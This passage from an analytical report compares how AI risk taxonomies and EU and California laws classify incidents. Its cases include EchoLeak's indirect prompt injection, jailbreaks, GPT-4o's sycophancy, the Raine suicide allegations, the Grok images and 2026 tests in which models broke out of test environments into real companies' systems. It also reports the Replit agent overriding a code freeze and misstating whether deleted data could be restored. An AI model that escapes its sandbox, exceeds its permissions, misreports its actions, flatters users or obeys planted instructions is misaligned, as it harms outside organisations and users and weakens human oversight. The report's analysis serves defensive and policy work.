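Another objection to calling the model the adversary is that it may make the developer look like a victim. The developer is still responsible, because it trained the model, chose its task and decided what it could reach. The label could also lead developers to focus entirely on restricting access, when training matters too. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1.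 The rates for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are hard to interpret because they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The arguments for the label are mostly about how to build defences, and those against it are mostly about motive and responsibility. A developer can therefore design a test environment as though the model will try to get out, without claiming that it wants to, and is still responsible if it gets out. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma similarly advises, "don't rely on intent, rely on controls". Anthropic now asks outside testers to have each model try to escape its environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins. It also asks them to state what is out of bounds as an instruction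 rather than a factual claim. A claim such as "you have no internet access" can be false, and in these tests it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Instructions alone still do not reliably stop an agent from doing damage. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before a harmful step, it stopped 90 per cent of the time, but this fell to 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Lemkin's freeze had failed in much the same way a year before.

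### How the affected organisations found out

Lemkin knew about the deletion almost at once because he was using the agent. The organisations whose systems the test models entered had no connection with the tests and no reason to expect an intrusion from an AI laboratory.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It found three incidents by the next day and sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one organisation went about three months or more without being told. The two organisations Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

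Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which the company found about seven months later, in August. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. By September it had told all the affected parties. The Philadelphia police also learned of the false tip, dated 18 July, only when Anthropic contacted them after reviewing its tests.

The three companies that Gemini hacked also waited to be told. Gemini entered their systems in May, but Google could not have told them for roughly two months because Irregular did not alert it until late July. Google says it informed all three companies and the federal authorities. It made the incident public only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google had thought public disclosure unnecessary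 because the model did no damage and disconnected, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty.

The comparison is weak because these three companies hadn't invited anyone and the report came months late. Meta said it would publish a full account once it had the facts.

Much of the delay came from a lack of monitoring. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests were over. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice. Once Anthropic looked, it found its first three cases in a day, so earlier checks would probably have taken little work.

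The delay mattered because someone else may be able to get in the same way the model did. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. The company could not fix the weakness until it knew about it, while the developer had a complete record of how its model had got in. Telling the company privately and at once would have protected it. Publishing its name before it had fixed the weakness might have attracted more intruders, and Anthropic has kept the organisations' names secret.

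## How the main taxonomies would classify these cases

Published taxonomies of AI risk often label the same case differently, partly because they classify different things. In EchoLeak, the email with disguised instructions was an attack, and the link filter that missed the outgoing address had a weakness. The flaw was a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, until Microsoft fixed it. If a criminal had used it on a customer, the theft would have been an incident, and the customer's loss would have been the harm. A list of attacks and a list of harms can therefore describe EchoLeak differently while agreeing on the facts.

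Psychological harm is harder to classify because it can happen without an attack. A catalogue of attacks may have no entry for it, or only one that fits if someone involved counts as an attacker.

### Attacks on AI systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The March 2025 edition of this taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, sorts each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

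An attacker of a generative AI system may want to stop it working for other people, make it produce what the attacker wants, or obtain private information. These goals correspond roughly to availability, integrity and confidentiality. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The attacker may be able to alter training data, send queries, change documents that the model will read, or modify the model itself. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from a full view of its weights to almost nothing.

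EchoLeak fits this scheme easily. The attacker's goal was a privacy compromise, and the attack took place after deployment. The attacker controlled a document the model would read and needed no access to the model's weights. Nearly three months before Microsoft published its record of EchoLeak, Vassilev and colleagues mentioned that attackers might use automatically loaded images to carry data out.

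They call this technique indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from a third party. They call it direct prompt injection when a user types instructions that override the developer's, and they define a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get past restrictions on the model's output. Their term "prompt injection" therefore covers some attacks by users as well as attacks like EchoLeak.

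An attack counts as misuse enablement regardless of what the restriction it bypasses was meant to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the same techniques tend to work against many models and for many kinds of misuse, so they can classify a jailbreak without specifying the harm. This is sensible for engineers who want to block a technique, but it puts a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear in the same class as one that makes it help with a biological weapon.

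The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Its entry for "misaligned outputs" comes under integrity violations and concerns outsiders who plant instructions in material the model reads, so it does not cover the GPT-4o update. Vassilev and colleagues say that resistance to attack is neither a complete solution to AI safety nor simply a part of it, and they leave the exact relationship to further work.

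ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. It covers more of what happens to people after an attack. Its *External Harms* technique (AML.T0048, as reproduced in MITRE's D3FEND database of defences) covers adversaries who abuse their access to a system to cause harm outside it, whether to an organisation, its users or the general public.

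One of the technique's subdivisions, *User Harm*, covers harms "directed at or felt by individual victims of the attack", such as financial and reputational harm. Another, *Societal Harm*, covers effects on the public or on vulnerable groups, such as children exposed to vulgar content. Lasting distress could fit under either, although neither definition names it. Both, however, are categories of harm caused by an adversary. MITRE ATLAS would therefore cover users' distress if a fraudster hijacked a counselling chatbot and frightened them, but not if the chatbot frightened them without an adversary's involvement.

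### OWASP's lists for models and agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes Top 10 lists that developers use to decide which security problems to tackle first. It released the 2026 edition of its list for language model applications in August 2026 and counted more than 10,000 downloads within 48 hours (OWASP, 2026). Its list for AI agents dates from December 2025.

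Each entry in these lists is a security risk, but some name a technique, others a design fault and others a result. EchoLeak therefore matches several at once. It used prompt injection, the top entry in the language model list, and it caused "sensitive information disclosure", the second. It also depended on the browser automatically fetching an image named in the model's answer. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells security software, the entry for improper output handling, now tenth, also covers that route. These labels are compatible, and a developer who used only the prompt injection label might overlook the need to fix the image route.

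OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than most bug bounties do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition covers input from "a legitimate user" or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The results can include harmful content, so a jailbreak counts, and an innocent question that confuses the model might too.

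OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, goes further because it covers failures that need no unusual input. It calls false or misleading output that appears credible a "core vulnerability" of applications that rely on language models. In one scenario, coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, so an attacker publishes malicious packages under those names and waits for developers to install them. In the other, a company's inaccurate chatbot for medical diagnosis harms patients, and the company loses in court. OWASP states that this did not require a malicious attacker.

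The CVE programme would not accept the second scenario as a vulnerability, because a CVE record identifies one flaw in one product. OWASP can include it because a Top 10 list is meant to warn developers about things that may go wrong.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP ranked risks by combining a vote of its members, which counted for three quarters of the result, with incidents from public vulnerability databases, which counted for one quarter. Of the 7,714 incidents it collected, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count, and it finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

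OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because security teams work hard to prevent them, so fewer succeed and reach a database. That is plausible, but members may also overestimate the danger, and the count alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The high count for misinformation is also hard to interpret, because anyone can see a wrong answer, while a successful data theft may go unnoticed.

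The agent list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), applies when a model can act through tools. It gives EchoLeak as the example of "agent goal hijack" and the Replit deletion as the example of "rogue agents", which it associates with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. That description seems strong for the Replit case, where the agent overrode a freeze and was wrong about whether the data could be restored. Excessive agency, third in the language model list, may be a better fit, because it covers damage from giving a model too many functions, permissions or freedoms. Replit's main repair, separating development databases from live ones, removed such a permission.

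### Risks, hazards and incidents

Four other widely used schemes start from what can go wrong for people and do not require an attacker.

NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), differs greatly from NIST's attack taxonomy. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, ranging from help with chemical or biological weapons to environmental damage. NIST labels some risks by their outcome and others by their source. The guidance is voluntary.

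Several of NIST's twelve categories relate to mental health. "Dangerous, violent, or hateful content" includes recommendations to self-harm. "Human-AI configuration" covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement, which NIST says could have negative psychological effects. "Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" includes intimate images made without consent, and NIST links their spread to worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. Prompt injection falls under "Information security". None of the twelve definitions mentions sycophancy.

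In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the risks into malfunctions, misuse by humans and wider effects on society. It puts human-AI configuration under misuse. That fits an engineer who trusts a system far beyond its stated limits, but not a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot designed to be friendly. NIST says some risks cut across the groups, but a company that adopted the grouping as it stands could still record dependence as the user's fault.

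The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing taxonomies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents the first edition, which contained 777 risks from 43 documents, and later updates have added more. The repository classifies each risk by subject and by cause. The classification by cause covers whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" option for when the answer is ambiguous or the original document doesn't specify it.

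The causal questions separate cases that a list of subjects might group together. For example, a false story that a propagandist requests from a chatbot may have the same words as one the chatbot invents. Both cases occur after deployment, but the first is classified as human and intentional, and the second normally as AI and unintentional. The scheme classifies risks as documents describe them, however, so anyone applying it to a real event has to decide whose action counts as the cause.

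MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, classifies a model's responses by hazard. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has twelve categories. Five are physical, including suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical, such as hate, privacy and defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. MLCommons sends a model thousands of test prompts in each category, counts the responses that break its rules and grades the model against reference systems.

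AILuminate includes psychological harm mainly where it may lead to physical injury. It has no category for delusion, dependence or flattery. Its prompts are single messages, so even in the suicide category it would miss a safeguard failure that appears only hundreds of messages into a conversation. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in this way.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in 2024 so that governments could count the same things. Under its definition, an AI incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities, the environment or a person's health. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The incident definition does not require an attacker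 or intent. Like the ISO/IEC guide, it refers to health without stating that this includes mental health, though the wording does not exclude it.

### Taxonomies of psychological harm

Two academic taxonomies are based on conversations and people's experiences of them. They give far more detail on psychological harm than the schemes above, but almost no detail on security.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts between 10,149 users and the companion app Replika, which users had posted on Reddit. They sorted the app's harmful behaviour into six categories: relational transgression (such as manipulation or disregard for the user), harassment and violence, verbal abuse and hate, self-inflicted harm, misinformation, and privacy violations. They also described four roles for the app. It is a perpetrator if it starts the harmful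 behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator if it starts the behaviour but leaves the user to carry it out. If the user starts the behaviour, the app is a facilitator when it actively takes part and an enabler when it only encourages or approves.

The roles are the most useful part for comparing cases, because they separate an app that introduces the idea of self-harm from one that agrees with it. The data can't show how common each behaviour is, because people are more likely to post a shocking or funny exchange than a dull one. An excerpt may also leave out what the user wrote earlier. The categories describe what the app did, so an excerpt can contain a harmful behaviour even if the user laughed it off.

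The taxonomy in *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 kinds of AI behaviour, 21 negative psychological impacts on users and 15 kinds of personal context. It draws on a survey of 283 people with experience of mental health problems who had used AI chatbots, and on later workshops with people who had similar experience. Context matters because the same reply can be harmless to one person and damaging to another, such as someone with a history of trauma.

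This taxonomy comes closest to separating a behavioural flaw from psychological harm. A developer can look for the behaviour in its own records, but has to ask people about its impact. The impacts in the taxonomy are self-reported, and people can be wrong about what made them feel worse. The researchers designed the survey to identify kinds of harm, not to measure how often they happen.

### Six cases compared

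The table applies each scheme's definitions to the cases. Only the OWASP agent list's label for EchoLeak comes from the scheme's publishers. The other labels are judgements, and several are debatable. In the table, "jailbreak" means a jailbreak that unlocks dangerous information for the person using it.

| Taxonomy and what it sorts | EchoLeak | Jailbreak | GPT-4o update | Raine allegations | Grok images | 2026 test incidents |
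|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 (attacks) | Privacy compromise | Misuse enablement | No category | Misuse enablement, if he bypassed a restriction | Misuse enablement, if the user bypassed a restriction | No category |
| MITRE ATLAS (adversary techniques) | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | No category | No category, unless he is the adversary | External harms | No category, unless the model is the adversary |
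| OWASP language model list, 2026 (security risks) | Prompt injection and two others | Prompt injection | Misinformation, in part | Prompt injection, in part | Prompt injection, if xAI did not intend the result | Excessive agency |
| OWASP agent list, 2025 (security risks) | Agent goal hijack | No category | No category | No category | No category | Rogue agents, arguably |
| NIST AI 600-1, 2024 (risks) | Information security; data privacy | Depends on the content | Human-AI configuration | Dangerous content; human-AI configuration | Abusive content | Information security, in part |
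| MIT repository (causes of risks) | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | Human or AI, unintentional | AI, unintentional, on the family's account | Human, intentional | AI, intent disputed |
| AILuminate 1.0, 2024 (hazardous responses) | No category | Depends on the content | Specialised advice, in part | Suicide and self-harm | Categories exist, but only for text | No category |
| OECD, 2024 (incidents and hazards) | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard, or incident if it harmed someone | Incident, if ChatGPT contributed | Incident | Incident |
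| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 (companion behaviour) | No category | No category | Enabler, for some replies | Self-inflicted harm | No category | No category |
| Chandra and colleagues, 2025 (behaviours and impacts) | No category | No category | Covered, if a user reports an impact | Covered | No category | No category |

The security schemes agree on the main facts of EchoLeak, and their gaps are predictable. The OECD label fits because the flaw could have led to harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. The label may seem milder than Microsoft's "critical" rating because the rating measures how severe the flaw was, not whether it caused harm.

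### Jailbreaks and the GPT-4o update

The schemes classify a jailbreak either by its method or by the model's output. MITRE ATLAS has an entry called *Direct* for prompts that an adversary types as a user, which includes misusing the model to generate harmful content of any kind. The NIST profile and AILuminate would instead classify the output, so a racist joke and a recipe for a nerve agent would go into separate categories even if the same prompt produced both. Developers need both labels because the method helps engineers block the prompt and the output helps them decide how urgently to do it.

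The term "prompt injection" can also mislead people who report jailbreaks. OWASP's definition includes jailbreaks, but OpenAI's safety bounty uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a stranger's text hijacks someone else's agent. A researcher who relied on the OWASP list could therefore report a jailbreak as a prompt injection in good faith and have the report rejected.

The GPT-4o update does not fit NIST's attack taxonomy or ATLAS, because nobody attacked the model. OWASP's misinformation entry is a closer fit, because it does not require an attacker and confident praise for a hopeless business plan is unsupported information that could influence a decision. But the update also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which a chatbot can do without saying anything false. For example, it can worsen a quarrel by telling an angry user that their sister was rude to them, even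 if she was.

MIT's causal questions raise a different problem, because whether the cause was human or AI depends on how far back one traces it. The model wrote the flattering replies, but OpenAI chose the reward signals and released the update despite its staff's doubts. Answering "human" directs attention to the release process, which is what OpenAI promised to change, while answering "AI" directs it to the model. The harm was unintentional in either case, because OpenAI did not expect the result.

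Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, then prompts exist that can trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves an opening for an attacker. This gives security staff a reason to read reports about sycophancy, even if another team has to fix it.

### The Raine allegations

The taxonomies differ most on Adam Raine's case. NIST's category of misuse enablement covers attackers who deliberately get around a technical restriction. If his claim to be "building a character" did that, the taxonomy would classify a suicidal 16-year-old as the attacker. ATLAS could record his death as harm to an individual victim only if he was also the adversary. Both schemes assume that the person who breaks a safeguard is not the person it was meant to protect.

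Vassilev and colleagues consider harm to users mainly under indirect prompt injection, where they note that the victim is often the system's primary user. Their example of a restriction that a direct attack might defeat is one that prevents harm "to others". A safeguard against self-harm is also a technical restriction, so the category of direct attacks can include defeating it, although the word "attacker" does not fit.

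OWASP's definition of prompt injection avoids this problem because a legitimate user's input can qualify. If OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to answer such requests, the definition would describe how the safeguard failed without implying that Raine did anything wrong. It would not cover the replies that the family says validated his suicidal thoughts before he needed any pretext. AILuminate has the simplest approach because it classifies only the response. A reply that encourages suicide breaks its rules whether the user is a novelist, a jailbreaker or a person in danger.

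The roles Zhang and colleagues define fit the dispute between the family and OpenAI better than any security category does. OpenAI says Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, which would make the chatbot at most a facilitator or an enabler. The family alleges that ChatGPT offered to write a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his parents. If ChatGPT raised either idea first, which the transcripts could show, it would have been more than an enabler for that part of the conversation.

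The OECD definition does depend on the effect. An incident requires an AI system to have led to harm, directly or indirectly, and no court has found that ChatGPT did. In a footnote on bias, NIST observes that harm assumes a baseline that the AI system made worse. In the Raine case, the baseline is what would have happened without ChatGPT, which no taxonomy can establish. A public database can reasonably list the case as an alleged incident, because requiring proof would exclude most psychological harm. Leaving out the word "alleged" would treat the claim as proven before the lawsuit is decided.

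### The Grok images

NIST's attack taxonomy would classify the Grok images by whether the user circumvented one of xAI's filters. Writing "floss" to get past a filter would count as enabling misuse, but asking for a bikini when no filter restricted it would not. The woman in the photograph might be unable to tell which had happened, and her distress would be the same. The distinction is useful to engineers who maintain the filters but has little to do with the harm.

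ATLAS requires only that an adversary abuse access to a system, so it can cover both requests. It also covers people who never used Grok, because its definition of "user harm", despite the name, refers to individual victims of the attack. MITRE's term for the abused system, "victim system", fits this case poorly because the system did what its users asked and the victims were people.

The NIST profile more directly lists intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and it describes the psychological damage that can follow. An image of a clothed or partly clothed woman may not count as intimate, but it could still fall under the same category as degrading content. NIST published the profile in July 2024, about 17 months before the abuse on X, so xAI could have found the risk in a free government document.

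The two taxonomies of psychological harm have no suitable category for the Grok case, because both are about people who talk to a chatbot and Grok's victims did not take part in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues could classify the case if a companion app had sent its user a degrading picture of that user.

### The 2026 test incidents

Most catalogues of attacks on AI treat the AI system as the target. When Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark entered real organisations' systems, they were the attackers, and their targets were mostly ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues discuss agents that an attacker hijacks with planted text, but nobody had hijacked these agents. From an affected company's point of view, ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, would describe the break-in well enough. It would classify the intruder's actions without specifying whether the intruder was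 a person.

Two OWASP entries could apply. The "excessive agency" entry fits because the models had both an open internet connection and permission to attack, and the test needed only one of these. The "rogue agents" entry fits if the models' own conduct was at fault, as Anthropic concluded, but summaries of this entry differ. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as compromised or misaligned ones that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, from a security vendor, emphasises misalignment that develops without an attacker. Anthropic found misaligned behaviour but no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the task, so the incidents match Indusface's description much better than TechRepublic's.

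The choice between the two entries affects the repair. A team that records excessive agency will cut off the internet connection, and one that records a rogue agent will look at training. Anthropic found reasons to do both. According to Invicti, the excessive agency entry in the 2026 list refers readers to the agent list when a model is an actor and not just a component, which suggests OWASP does not expect one entry to be enough.

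NIST's generative AI profile covers this case only partly. Its information security risk includes AI that makes vulnerabilities easier to discover and exploit, but this description seems to be written with human attackers in mind. NIST also deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was reasonable in 2024, but an agent has since broken into a real company during a test, so this risk is no longer speculative.

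Under MIT's question about intent, these intrusions could reasonably be classified as intentional, because the models were trying to get into the systems they attacked and entry was the expected result of pursuing their goal. They could also be classified as unintentional, because the developers did not expect the models to enter a real company. The timing is unusual too, since developers often run such tests before they release a model. A company that assumes harm to outsiders begins at deployment would not be looking for it during testing.

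The OECD definition is the easiest to apply to these cases because it includes harm from the development of an AI system as well as its use, regardless of what the model or the tester intended. Copying personal data or altering accounts would normally count as harm to rights or property. Where a model reached a system without taking or changing anything, "hazard" may be the better term.

Companies can handle some of these disagreements by recording several labels for one event. A record of the Grok images might list the method (a plain request or a bypassed filter), the content, the person harmed and whether the harm is confirmed. The 2026 OWASP list makes this easier with an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the NIST profile. Such a mapping works well for EchoLeak, which has a counterpart in most security schemes. It helps less with the GPT-4o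 update because ATLAS has no entry for a model that flatters users without having been attacked, so a cross-reference can only point to the closest existing entry.

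## What the law treats as a security incident or a harm

A company can give one event several labels, but the law requires it to report the event only if the facts meet a statute's definition. The EU's AI Act, California's laws on chatbots and frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), and New York's RAISE Act contain such definitions. These laws separate security from harm in different ways. The EU postponed some of its rules in 2026.

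### Manipulation and psychological harm in the EU

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to that person or others, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also prohibits systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

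Neither ban requires an attacker, and damage to someone's mental health can be enough. The Act's preamble mentions psychological health alongside physical health and financial interests. In its guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission accepts that psychological harm can be significant. It tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of its examples is a companion app whose human-like emotional cues make users attached to it in a way that resembles addiction and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

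The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The ban already applied, although authorities could not impose fines until August. If a user put their savings into a hopeless business because the model praised the plan, the case might well meet the conditions on decisions and harm. It is less clear whether the model's flattery was a "purposefully manipulative" technique, because OpenAI did not intend it. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, since they state that a model can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without its developer intending it. OpenAI could reply that agreeing with someone openly is not manipulation.

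The ban on exploiting vulnerable people also covers some users more clearly than others. A teenager qualifies by age, and a person with schizophrenia probably qualifies because disability in EU law includes long-term mental impairment. An adult in a first, sudden crisis may have none of the listed characteristics but be just as easy to harm.

### Cybersecurity and serious incidents

The AI Act deals with attacks separately, in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that sort job applicants. These systems must cope with errors and faults. They must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance, for example by poisoning the training data. This resembles Lin and colleagues' distinction between accidents and attacks. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits people who send malicious emails, but it poorly fits people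 who type jailbreaks into a product they have an account and permission to use.

Companies now have longer to comply with Article 15 because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS says has been in force since 2 December 2026.

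Under the Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition does not require an attack. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists wrong classifications, sharp falls in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents, according to Hunton.

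The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots, because a person's own act always comes between a chatbot's reply and a suicide. Standard Intelligence gives the comparable example of a system whose faulty medical analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient.

It is less clear whether "health" includes mental health. The draft guidance mentions life-threatening illness, bodily impairment and hospitalisation, which suggests a focus mainly on physical medicine. But being admitted to hospital with psychosis is also hospitalisation, and nothing in the definition excludes it. Since the Act's preamble treats psychological health as worth protecting, the broader reading seems better. Months of dependence on a chatbot without medical treatment would be much harder to fit within the definition.

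Latham & Watkins explain that Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. The provider has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread breaches of fundamental rights, ten days to report a death, and 15 days in most other cases.

This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain whether anyone has to report under it yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which contains the duty, is in a later chapter, but section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, providers may have no systems to report on. Even once they do, an ordinary chatbot would probably be exempt, because general conversation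 is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Incidents with the largest models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on general-purpose models, and the AI Act has separate duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Freshfields note that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover these reports. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's full enforcement role began a year later.

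A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to health within 15. The code specifies that harm to health can be mental or physical, which removes the doubt about mental harm for its signatories. It classes both the theft of a model's weights and a user's severe mental illness as serious incidents, with different deadlines.

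A signatory must report once it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model led to the harm, a lower standard than proof in court. But the signatory makes that judgement first, so a company that denies a link, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, might conclude that it has nothing to report. The AI Office could disagree, but it would need to learn of the death from someone else.

### California's chatbot laws

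California deals with psychological harm more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

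The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is not a human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. It must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

An operator without a protocol breaks SB 243 even if nobody attacks the chatbot or is harmed. But a person can sue only if a violation caused them "injury in fact". They can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and a court order. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could be large. SB 243 does not define injury in fact, so courts will have to decide how much distress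 qualifies.

It is also uncertain whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which are marketed as companions. The law firm ZwillGen thinks the law's definition is presumably meant to cover most general-purpose language models. This seems the better reading, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how it is marketed. The exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used for nothing else, and many people confide in ChatGPT.

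From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They do not have to report deaths or individual conversations. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and would have required outside auditors to check their compliance.

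The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts, and the first chatbot refers 9,500 of them to a helpline while the second refers 2,000. The second chatbot would fail to refer 8,000 users and the first only 500, yet the second operator would report the smaller number and might appear to have fewer users in crisis.

In September 2026, California went further to protect children with SB 1119. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law replaces SB 243's duties towards minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties do not start until 1 July.

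Operators will have to take reasonable measures to address excessive flattery and to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or to rely on the chatbots for emotional support. A California prosecutor will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and their parents can also sue over these failures, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious harm.

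Under Adam's Law, an operator that knows a child user has died or seriously harmed themselves in connection with chatbot conversations must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. These duties would preserve evidence for a dispute like the Raines', but they do not include reporting to the state. Anyone will be able to report an incident to the operator, and the attorney general must set up a public reporting channel by 1 January 2028.

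### Critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin (2025), is mainly about catastrophes. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
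- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

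The theft of a model's weights is a security event by any definition in use, but California's SB 53 classifies it as a safety incident and requires a report only if someone is hurt. The European code requires a report within five days, even if nobody has been harmed. By the time someone is hurt, the thief may have shared the weights widely, so a report may come too late to contain the theft.

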